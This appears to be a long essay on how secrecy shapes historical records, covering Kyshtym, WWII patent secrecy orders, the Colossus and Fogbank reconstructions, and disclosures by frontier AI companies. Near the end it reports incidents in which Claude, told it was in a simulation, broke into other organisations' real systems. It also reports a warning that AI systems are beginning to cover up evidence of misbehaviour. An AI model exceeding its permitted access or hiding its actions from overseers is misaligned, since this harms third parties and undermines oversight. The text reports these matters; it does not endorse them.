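On 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste dried out and heated up until the salts in it detonated. The explosion contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long, and the authorities eventually evacuated about 10,000 people. They did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. It became known by the name of Kyshtym, the nearest town shown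 on maps, because Mayak's own town was left off them.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in London, mentioned the 1957 Kyshtym nuclear disaster in passing in a *New Scientist* article in November 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish". Lev Tumerman, a physicist who had emigrated to Israel, then wrote that he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen road signs telling drivers to keep their windows shut and not to stop.

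Medvedev had no access to secret files, so he went to the library. His book *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979) is built mainly on papers that Soviet biologists had published in ordinary scientific journals. From the late 1960s they had written a great deal about strontium and caesium in wild plants, soil, animals and lakes, without saying where the radioactivity came from. Some implied that they had added it themselves as an experiment. Medvedev reasoned from the details in four steps:

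1. The researchers had caught so many large fish, especially pike, that their lake must have been far too big for anyone to contaminate on purpose.
2. The plants and animals they listed lived together in the Urals, and in one paper the censor had missed a reference to the Chelyabinsk region, where Mayak is.
3. The papers gave the time since the contamination began, and counting back led to 1957 or 1958.
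4. An area that large, contaminated all at once, implied an accident with stored nuclear waste.

The biologists' papers had probably got past the censors because each revealed so little on its own. Something similar happened with Windscale. When an MP asked in 1988 for the earliest official mention of the polonium released in the fire, the minister cited two scientific papers from 1958 (Hansard, 1988).

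Others could check Medvedev's argument because his sources were public. John Trabalka and colleagues at Oak Ridge went through the same literature and agreed that a major accident had occurred, most likely a chemical explosion in stored waste. They also compared Soviet maps from before and after the accident and found that the names of about thirty small communities had disappeared. In 1982, two analysts at Los Alamos, Diane Soran and Danny Stillman, doubted the explosion and instead blamed years of careless waste disposal. The Soviet admission showed that Medvedev and the Oak Ridge group were right about the main point.

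Medvedev was less successful at working out facts that biologists had no reason to record. He thought the waste had been buried in the ground, but it was in a cooled tank. In his first article he wrote of hundreds of deaths, whereas Soviet officials said in 1989 that the explosion itself had killed nobody. The biologists' data on fish could not confirm or refute the officials' claim.

The Central Intelligence Agency had been collecting reports of the accident since about 1959. It released some of them, heavily redacted, in 1977 after campaigners associated with Ralph Nader filed a Freedom of Information Act request. Nader suspected that the agency had kept quiet to avoid alarming Americans who lived near nuclear plants. That is plausible, given how the Atomic Energy Commission had handled its own embarrassments, but the released papers contain no explanation. The agency also had informants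 and spy flights over the Urals to protect, and its reports were vague enough that analysts may not have been sure what had happened. Hill's outburst is even weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because he may not have known about the accident.

### What brought the errors out

| Case | Who knew, and how soon | What the public heard at first | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin | Some NSA analysts doubted the attack within days | A false account | A leak, a records request and a newspaper story |
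| Windscale | Penney, the Authority and Macmillan, within three weeks | A fair summary with a slanted introduction | The thirty-year rule |
| Radiation experiments | The researchers and commission officials, from the start | Very little | A reporter who named the patients |
| Kyshtym | Soviet officials at once, the CIA within about two years | Nothing | An exile's article, then a change of Soviet policy |

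In these four cases, the people responsible soon knew about the error, and secrecy kept other people from learning of it. The weakness of the Allied convoy cipher differed in that the people responsible for the cipher went a long time without knowing about it.

Only the Windscale report became public because it had reached a set release date. In the other cases, an outsider first had to learn, usually by accident, that there was something to look for. Aid heard historians talking about an article he could not read. Medvedev had heard about the explosion from colleagues before he left the Soviet Union. Welsome found a footnote about human plutonium injections in a report on animal experiments that she was reading for a different story.

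## Measured effects of secrecy orders on wartime patents

Most of these errors came to light by luck, so nobody can tell from them how often secrecy distorts a record. Patents allow a broader test. During the Second World War, the United States ordered about 11,200 patent applications secret, then later released most of them on a single day. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2023), the Duke University economist Daniel Gross used government files to measure what happened to these inventions afterwards.

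### How the orders worked

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention in return for publishing it. A secrecy order suspended both the publication and the monopoly. In July 1940 Congress revived a First World War law that let the Patent Office withhold any application whose disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". From 1941 an inventor who disclosed an invention under a secrecy order risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer their work to the government and seek payment if the patent was eventually granted.

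Examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four agencies, including Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development. A single reviewer could impose secrecy, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it. An official told Bush in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

The Patent Office made roughly one in 25 applications secret during the war, and well over a third of radar applications. The rate is now far lower, at about 50 of the 600,000 applications filed each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

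On 30 August 1945 the new Patent Commissioner, Casper Ooms, cancelled the wartime secrecy orders still in force, effective 30 November, except where an agency asked to keep one. By then the agencies had lifted some orders, mostly in 1945, and the Patent Office had granted about 18 per cent of the secret patents that Gross later traced. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

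### Why the common end date helps

Reviewers tended to pick important inventions for secrecy orders. Later patents cited the secret patents more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison would therefore make it look as if secrecy had made inventions more influential.

Gross compared inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. An application from the summer of 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for less than a year. Most of the orders ended together, so the length of secrecy depended mainly on when the inventor had applied and very little on how good the invention was. For each year, Gross measured the gap in later citations between secret and open patents in the same technical class, then looked at how that gap changed between 1940 and 1945. If the secret inventions were better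 than the open ones by the same margin in both years, that advantage cancels out and leaves the effect of the extra time in secrecy.

The method fails if reviewers became more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better to begin with. Gross found no sign of this in the reviewers' memoranda. A patent's length helps predict how many citations it will receive, and the secret patents did not grow longer relative to the others. Reviewers imposed secrecy on about 25 per cent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. They may have become less strict, or examiners may have been sending them a more select group.

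He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about three quarters of the total, in the files of three agencies. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. The quarter he did not identify are mixed in with the open patents, which should make any effect of secrecy look smaller than it was. He also checked 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open. If the results came from the kind of invention reviewers considered, rather than from secrecy itself, these patents should show the same pattern.

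Secret applications from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than comparable open ones, and by 1945 the difference was negligible. The extra delay was short compared with the delays for GCHQ or Colossus.

### Who lost citations

The table shows how the citation gap changed from its 1940 level, in percentage points. A positive figure means secret patents from that year did better, relative to open ones, than secret patents from 1940 did. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true figure probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

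| Year of application | Holders without OSRD contracts | OSRD contractors | All patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | +2.6 (4.1) | −5.0 (3.5) | −2.4 (2.4) |
| 1942 | +4.8 (3.8) | −1.6 (3.1) | +1.1 (2.2) |
| 1943 | +8.6 (4.2) | −4.0 (3.0) | +1.8 (2.3) |
| 1944 | +6.9 (4.4) | −2.4 (3.4) | +2.0 (2.6) |
| 1945 | +12.9 (4.4) | −1.6 (4.0) | +3.0 (2.7) |

Secrecy orders show no reliable effect on later citations across all patents. An effect appears only among patents from firms and individuals without an OSRD research contract. In this group, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open patents to receive any citation by 1979, with a standard error of 3.3. For patents from 1945, the gap had shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the secret patents. Patents that reviewers considered for secrecy but left open show no such trend.

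About 86 per cent of these holders' patents received at least one citation, so 12.9 points is an improvement of roughly 15 per cent. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives that figure as the main result and adds that the effect was weaker for war contractors. The final version shows no detectable effect for contractors, who held between 60 and 80 per cent of the secret patents, so the best-known finding applies to a minority of the secret inventions.

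Gross suggests that contractors escaped the effect because they could get permission to share an invention, especially with military suppliers. If he is right, a secret invention could still have influence, as long as the people able to build on it were allowed to know about it.

The effect is clearest for whether a patent received at least one or two citations. For four or more citations, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether secrecy mattered. Gross also found that secret patents from 1945 received about 1.7 times as many total citations as those from 1940 (his text and table give slightly different figures). This estimate is less convincing because it does not compare patents within the same technical class.

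### A missing generation

A few years of secrecy could reduce an invention's citations over several decades either because people forgot it for good or because they missed the chance to build on it early and took it up later. To distinguish these possibilities, Gross checked the filing dates of the citing patents. Among holders without OSRD contracts, the secret patents of 1945 had a clear advantage over those of 1940 in citations from patents filed three years later (22.7 points, standard error 7.6) and four years later (18.6 points, standard error 8.5). After five years or more, he found no reliable difference. He calls this a "missing generation" of follow-on inventions.

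Citation records for the war years are incomplete because the Patent Office did not print citations on patents until February 1947. A patent from 1943 that drew on a secret invention of 1940 may have left no record of the link. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same age, which should have lost citations similarly. He also repeated the main test with new technical words from patent titles, which he could track throughout the war, and again found that longer secrecy was associated with less use later. That sample was small, with fewer than a hundred words from secret patents.

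The loss of follow-on work matters for credit because inventors become known partly through the people who extend their inventions. When a secrecy order ended, the filing date still protected the inventor's claim to priority. But the colleagues and rivals who might have improved the invention in its first years, and named its inventor, had worked on something else. Someone entering the field later could easily learn it from people who had published in the meantime. This effect on credit is an inference, since Gross followed patents and did not study reputations.

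Patent citations are an imperfect guide to reputation. *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019) notes that, unlike citations in scientific papers, they have the legal function of showing how an invention relates to earlier ones. *Fame and Obsolescence* (2016) advises caution because inventors, attorneys and examiners all add them, for various reasons. In the period Gross studied, examiners seem to have added nearly all of them. A citation from those years shows that an examiner thought two inventions were closely related, but the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier one.

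Another possible explanation is that examiners knew the long-secret patents less well. Gross doubts this because some examiners had seen the applications and nearly all the orders had ended before any printed citations appeared. He also argues that unfamiliarity would have affected early and late applications equally. This argument is less persuasive, because a patent kept out of the ordinary files for five years could well have been harder to remember than one kept out for six months.

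Evidence from a later period supports the general finding. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied American secrecy orders on applications filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they counted citations to the earlier patents on which the secret ones had built. They compared 505 of these earlier patents with 1,244 similar patents whose successors were not kept secret. While an order of more than three years was in force, the 505 patents received about 41 per cent fewer new citations, or 29 per cent fewer under a different statistical model. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect, because patents at that time normally stayed unpublished for about two years.

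The shortfall continued to grow for five years after release, so the recovery was slower than the one Gross found. The shortfall was also concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby apparently managed without the published patent, perhaps because they already shared much of the knowledge in it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to firms that choose secrecy.

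### Firms that left the field

Gross also asked whether secrecy orders changed what firms worked on. He compared firms that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. Firms whose wartime applications in the field were all made secret were about 27 percentage points (standard error 9) less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than firms with hardly any secret applications, after allowing for their pre-war records. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was largest for small firms, and there was no reliable effect among OSRD contractors.

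Firms may have given up on these fields, or they may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because small firms reacted most, and he would expect large firms to be the ones that switched to trade secrets.

His comparison has a weakness. Every firm in it had at least one secrecy order, so a firm that made only one wartime application in a field counts as entirely secret. Such firms may already have been leaving the field. His estimates account for lasting differences between firms, but not for how many applications each made during the war.

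He found no lasting damage at the level of whole fields. Patenting in the technical classes with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. Patenting in these classes dipped from 1946 to 1948, but the government was winding down its war research at the same time.

### The Du Pont catalogues

Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching five catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont issued between 1938 and 1956. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them in the titles of secret patents. None of the 45 appeared in the 1944 catalogue and one appeared in the 1946 edition, whereas about one in ten of the other terms appeared in each. By 1949 there was no reliable difference between the two groups.

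The estimated shortfall was about 9 points in both years, with standard errors of 3 and 4, but this amounts to four or five missing words in each catalogue. Only 13 of the secret terms came from Du Pont's own patents, too few to test separately. The result also weakened when Gross allowed for single-letter scanning errors in matching the terms. Gross writes in a summary for a general audience that secret inventions "were temporarily precluded from being commercialised", but a handful of words from one company's catalogues cannot establish this.

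### Did the orders keep technology out of view?

Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945, counting how often they were used in the text of open patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as use of the other new words. It then jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, the average word from a secret title gained about 0.4 more uses per million words than other new words, with a standard error of 0.2. There was no jump in the use of words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open.

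One would expect this timing if secrecy had worked, and Gross concludes that it did. But two of his examples, "fission" and "penicillin", appeared in scientific journals before the programme began. Their later popularity surely owes more to Hiroshima and the mass production of antibiotics than to the end of the secrecy orders. Reviewers chose inventions that bore directly on the war, and the public was bound to hear more about those once it was over. Military classification also eased in 1945, and Gross cannot separate its effects from those of the secrecy orders.

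The wartime secrecy system as a whole probably kept much of this technology out of print. Scanned books cannot show whether it also kept the technology from enemies, because a spy's report would not appear in them.

### The bomb's patents

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents. A government list contains 1,073 of the project's patent applications, but Ooms's order did not release them, and half of those that became patents took almost 12 years or longer to be granted. Including them would have spoiled a comparison that depends on secrecy ending on the same date. Secrecy also lasted longest on these patents, so the study cannot show how a decade or more of it affects an invention's influence.

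According to Wellerstein's article *Patenting the bomb*, the government secretly tried to monopolise patents for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The Patent Office stamped the applications secret and stored them in a vault without examining them. Wellerstein told the public broadcaster WVIA (2008) that patenting went "against all of the rules of Manhattan Project security", which depended on compartmentalisation and code names.

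A patent file is useful to historians because it records a date and an inventor, but it usually leaves out the technicians who made the device work, the designs that failed, and the arguments over whether to build it.

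## What rebuilding lost technology shows about written records

A patent should describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, but hardly anyone tests this by building the invention from the patent alone. Engineers have come close to running that test on two products of secret programmes. Volunteers in Britain rebuilt Colossus after officials had destroyed the machines and many of the drawings, and an American nuclear agency tried to remake a warhead material that its own plant had produced for years. Both groups eventually succeeded, but neither could do it from the surviving papers alone.

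### Rebuilding Colossus

Two Colossi went to GCHQ after the war. In 1960 officials had them destroyed and the mechanical drawings burnt. Don Horwood's "A technical description of Colossus I", the classified report that Randell's request had prompted, restored some of the lost information. Horwood had worked on the machine as an engineer, and its main designers were still alive when he wrote.

In 1993 Tony Sale, an engineer who had been restoring early computers at the Science Museum in London, began gathering material for a rebuild of Colossus. Sale's *The Colossus Mk2 Rebuild* lists eight photographs taken in 1945 and some fragments of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept "quite illegally". Sale (2006) also lists brief descriptions by Flowers, Coombs and Chandler, and says that he spent nine months studying the photographs and redrawing the racks on a computer. In ITPro's *Q&A* he called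 the job "reverse engineering, squared".

None of these accounts mentions Horwood's report, yet Randell says Sale later called it "absolutely essential" to him when he started. The popular story of a computer rebuilt from eight photographs therefore leaves out a secret technical history written by someone who knew the original machine. Sale may not have felt free to mention it in the 1990s.

Sale also had help from the original engineers. In June 1994 Coombs, who had developed the later Mark 2 model, gave him all his wartime notes, including circuit diagrams. Sale thought the notes "really made the rebuild possible". Arnold Lynch, who had designed the optical tape reader, designed it again to his own specification. If Sale had started fifteen years later, he would probably have had neither man's help.

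The most useful documents on how the codebreakers had used Colossus came from the United States. In 1995 the NSA released about 5,000 wartime documents after a freedom of information request. They included a report by Albert Small, an American who had worked with Colossus at Bletchley. Sale writes in *The Colossus Rebuild Project* that until he obtained the report in late 1996, he knew nothing about any circuits on the backs of the front racks except the counters. Small described an attack on a cipher rather than the machine's wiring, but once the volunteers knew what the operators did, they could see where some of their circuit fragments belonged.

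Sale guessed wrongly which logic circuits belonged to which switches on a large panel that only the Mark 2 had. He made the mistake during the eighteen months he stayed away from the site after the Bletchley Park Trust banned him in September 2000. A volunteer, David Stanley, wired the whole panel according to Sale's guess, then spent nearly six months rewiring it after tests in 2002 revealed the error. Judging by its title, Horwood's report covered only the first model, so it may not have helped with this panel.

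The volunteers designed some of the control circuits themselves. They could not find the right IBM typewriter, so they used a 1950s machine. They replaced the tape reader's amplifier circuit with one that Sale had built for a replica of Heath Robinson, because it gave a better signal.

In May 2004 the machine found the positions of all five chi wheels for a test message. The volunteers had made the message by re-enciphering a decrypted German text with wheel patterns from the wartime reports of another American, Walter Fried. By then the project had taken more than 6,000 days of volunteer work. According to Google Arts & Culture, the museum at Bletchley unveiled a fully working Mark 2 on 15 November 2007.

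Sale reports in *The Colossus Rebuild Project, evolving to the Colossus Mk 2* that by 1996 the rebuild had shown that the tape could run at its wartime speed and that valve circuits could imitate the German cipher wheels. Later tests confirmed that the reconstructed circuits could carry out the codebreakers' procedure. But a working machine is weaker evidence about the details of the original, because different circuits can do the same job. The volunteers discovered the error in the switch panel only because the panel failed, so the machine could still contain mistakes that don't affect how it runs.

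The rebuild also could not show who had supported Flowers in 1943, which historians had to work out from letters. It did not settle whether Colossus was programmable, either. Visitors had been able to watch the rebuilt machine running for years before Haigh and Priestley concluded that Colossus was not programmable.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge made it from 1975 to 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

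The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated what went wrong. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the makers had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The production buildings were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA recognised the danger at the start and planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA used the pilot plant less than intended because it moved the money to other warheads. It dropped the substitute early, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly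 because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA called that kind of assumption "often wrong".

In March 2007 problems emerged in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to keep the project on schedule, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. The Washington Examiner treats the $23 million as separate from the $69 million, which counts the substitute twice.

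Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* later pointed readers to. The quality of the original material had depended on an accidental feature of the old process. Its makers did not know this, so they had never specified, measured or controlled the feature. An improvement in the new process removed it. Once investigators understood what was missing, they deliberately restored the feature and monitored it.

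More careful record-keeping of the usual kind would probably not have prevented this, because people write down what they think is important. Interviews with the retired staff would have had the same limitation. Nobody had the missing knowledge, so Fogbank is not an example of tacit knowledge, although it is often used as one. Samples and raw measurements from the old production runs might have been more useful than a better manual, since people can keep them without knowing which details will matter. Notes on failures could also have provided clues, since the new team ran into production failures like those the original scientists had noted.

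*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, a Los Angeles Times article from May 2009, said the delay seemed to confirm fears about disappearing expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that GAO had described a terribly mismanaged programme, not a lack of technical skill. The dispute mattered politically because supporters of a new type of warhead were citing Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old ones.

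GAO's evidence supports both explanations. The new plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, so better management might have left enough time to solve the problem. But NNSA needed two years of practice only because it no longer knew how to make the material.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had warned of a loss like this several years before NNSA tried to make Fogbank again. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued in four steps:

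1. Science depends partly on tacit knowledge.
2. Designing nuclear weapons requires a good deal of this knowledge.
3. Designers pass it on in person to the next generation.
4. If design work stops and nobody takes over from the last designers, anyone who starts again later will have to reinvent much of it.

They called this "uninvention" in a qualified sense. In a summary for The Independent, they accepted that a country could reinvent the bomb but thought it would be harder than people assumed.

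Their evidence came from the history of how nuclear weapons were developed and spread, and from what designers remembered. Edward Teller, for example, recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. But many of the laboratory's staff ended up working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that senior managers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the other American design laboratory, have also said repeatedly in separate interviews that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement.

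This testimony calls for some caution, because designers who say that nobody can replace their judgement have an interest in the laboratories' funding and in nuclear testing. Versions of their argument date back to the first proposals for a test ban in the early 1950s. The spread of the bomb is also hard to interpret, because a country that takes a long time to copy one may be short of uranium or money rather than skill.

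In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Spinardi and MacKenzie define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Archivists can help preserve knowledge that people never wrote down, but they can do very little to preserve skill that nobody can put into words.

Weapons laboratories have lost some knowledge that could have been written down. In a news article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a manager, McCoy, said that staff working to deadlines had left many things unrecorded and had not updated the drawings. Los Alamos brought back a retired designer, Dr Richter, to teach in a three-year course and write a textbook for it. He could evidently put some of what he knew into words, though a colleague, Dr Pedicini, said the laboratory also had to pass on "intuition".

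Fogbank supports the modest version of the argument, that losing tacit knowledge makes a weapons technology harder to rebuild. NNSA had made the material before, but it took until 2008 to produce it successfully again, and the work involved reinvention. However, NNSA succeeded with almost none of the original experts, which suggests the knowledge had not been lost for good. It also had the pilot plant and plenty of money, which a country restarting after full disarmament might lack. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, more cautiously treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with the removal of materials and institutions.

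### Separating secrecy from ordinary loss

Much of what happened to Fogbank could have happened in any factory. Workers retired and the plant closed, and GAO does not blame classification for the shortage of records. The University of Manchester's *Getting on with the construction* describes how volunteers in the 1990s rebuilt an early Manchester computer that had never been secret. They also had to study circuit diagrams and photographs to work out how the parts functioned. Apollo was one of the most public engineering projects in history. Rand Simberg, an aerospace consultant quoted by the Washington Examiner, still doubts that the United States could easily repeat the Moon landings, because most of the people responsible are old or dead and much of their work was "more art than science".

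Secret programmes can also keep good records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which closed long ago, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), Jason Kritter writes that the plant's staff documented every process in detail and that Los Alamos still relies on their records. Kritter runs the division responsible for such records, so he is not a neutral judge of their value, but the example shows that a successor can still use a secret plant's records after the plant closes.

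Secrecy destroyed part of the record of Colossus. Officials deliberately burnt the drawings, and the engineers were not allowed to keep copies. Sale had circuit diagrams only because some engineers broke the rules and kept them. He had detailed accounts of the machine's use because American visitors had written their own reports and an American agency had kept them.

With Fogbank, secrecy mainly removed the chance of outside help. Dennis Ruddy, a former manager at Oak Ridge, said that the material, its composition, its use and "the process itself" were all classified, so no rival firm could make it and no university chemist could publish a paper on why some batches failed. Few people learned the process, so few were left to ask. In open industry, more people would have had the chance to notice the crucial feature, though they might have overlooked it too.

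Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the episode. In August 2008, Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* reported that officials would not confirm any trouble with Fogbank, about seven months before GAO described it publicly. In a list of questions and answers issued a year later and reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA still declined to say what the material was or did. Independent chemists therefore cannot check Los Alamos's explanation of the failure.

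A secret archive can be hard to use even when it is well kept. Los Alamos has accumulated millions of weapons documents, and most of the people who wrote them have gone. The laboratory calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them. It now has a search tool, Terrier, that covers more than two million documents, but staff can open a file only if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. An engineer may therefore be unable to read an old report that would solve a problem.

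## The record of frontier AI development so far

Historians can already read thousands of pages about how companies develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish their own risk assessments, and their leaders give frequent interviews. Former executives have testified under oath, a lawsuit has exposed private emails and a diary, and outside assessors have started working inside both companies. Much of this evidence appeared within months or a few years of the events, far sooner than the evidence on Colossus or the atomic bomb. No law obliges the companies ever to open their files, so most of the evidence became public because someone chose to release it or sued to get it.

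### What the companies publish

A company usually issues a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. These documents follow public releases, so they reveal little about models that only staff use. Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger of its models acting against the company's intentions, lists the weaknesses of its own argument and discusses unreleased models. It also has a section on redactions, whereas Smyth's readers in 1945 had no comparable guide to what officials had removed.

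Readers who know that a passage is missing still cannot tell how it would change their view. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also showed a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

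Anthropic treats faster research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold. The review appeared about three months after the original report.

Companies sometimes correct their own accounts too. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth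 incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the corrected total and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

The correction took six weeks, and Anthropic made the correction only because the company was preparing material for an outsider. It also depended on the transcripts still existing. No human could read all 481 million, so Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. To check the conclusion, a historian would need to know what the transcripts contain and how reliably Claude spots such incidents. The logs may also become less trustworthy. A summary in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record what they do.

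Company publications seldom preserve advice that the company rejected. OpenAI made an exception in 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and modify. It asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a modified version might be. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR published its own summary of the exercise, so historians can compare the two accounts.

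### Two accounts of GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI published a page on its approach to safety that included a short history of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The company contrasted the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, will arrive in a sudden jump with the view that it will arrive gradually. OpenAI argued that developers who expect a jump should treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and said it had handled GPT-2 this way. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn by releasing each system and watching what happens.

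Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* takes its title from his complaint. Brundage said the release was "100% consistent" with the gradual approach the company now favoured. OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said this approach had not depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI, and that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

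The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In its February announcement, OpenAI said it was being cautious because people might use the model to do harm, for example by writing fake news, impersonating others online or automating spam. It did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. The company released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

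Some evidence also supports OpenAI's later account. In February 2019 the company said it was "not releasing the trained model" and promised only to discuss the policy again in six months. It explained the staged release in May, so Brundage's account makes the initial plan look more settled than the announcement did. OpenAI was also more cautious than it needed to be, although nobody could have known that in February.

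Brundage helped write OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release, so that report is not independent evidence for his version. The published documents don't show what people inside the company argued about before the announcement. If anyone had privately justified the caution by saying that a jump to AGI was possible, the evidence would be in internal messages. The dispute had practical consequences because OpenAI was using the history of GPT-2 to explain its current policy. Brundage worried that the company was making people who raised concerns prove that a danger was imminent before anyone would act.

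### What former staff can say

Brundage could contradict his former employer, OpenAI, in public, but a year earlier many former employees believed they could not. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

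Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

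The promise not to criticise the company in OpenAI's exit terms damaged the historical record more than an ordinary nondisclosure agreement would have. A nondisclosure agreement keeps facts out of every witness's account, whether or not the witness admires the company. The promise silenced only critics, so it biased the testimony of people who left before May 2024 in OpenAI's favour. Historians using interviews from those years need to know whether the speaker had signed.

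The change left nondisclosure agreements in place, and the law protects only certain disclosures. American securities rules prohibit companies from stopping staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had stopped staff from making such reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives AI workers more specific protection. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report breaches of the Act to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They can also report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers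 must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The Act does not protect an employee who takes the same information to a journalist or historian. It also exempts these reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but the reports themselves could be as inaccessible to the public as classified files. These rules may be the right way to protect witnesses and deal with dangers quickly, but they add little to the public record.

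### What Musk v. Altman exposed

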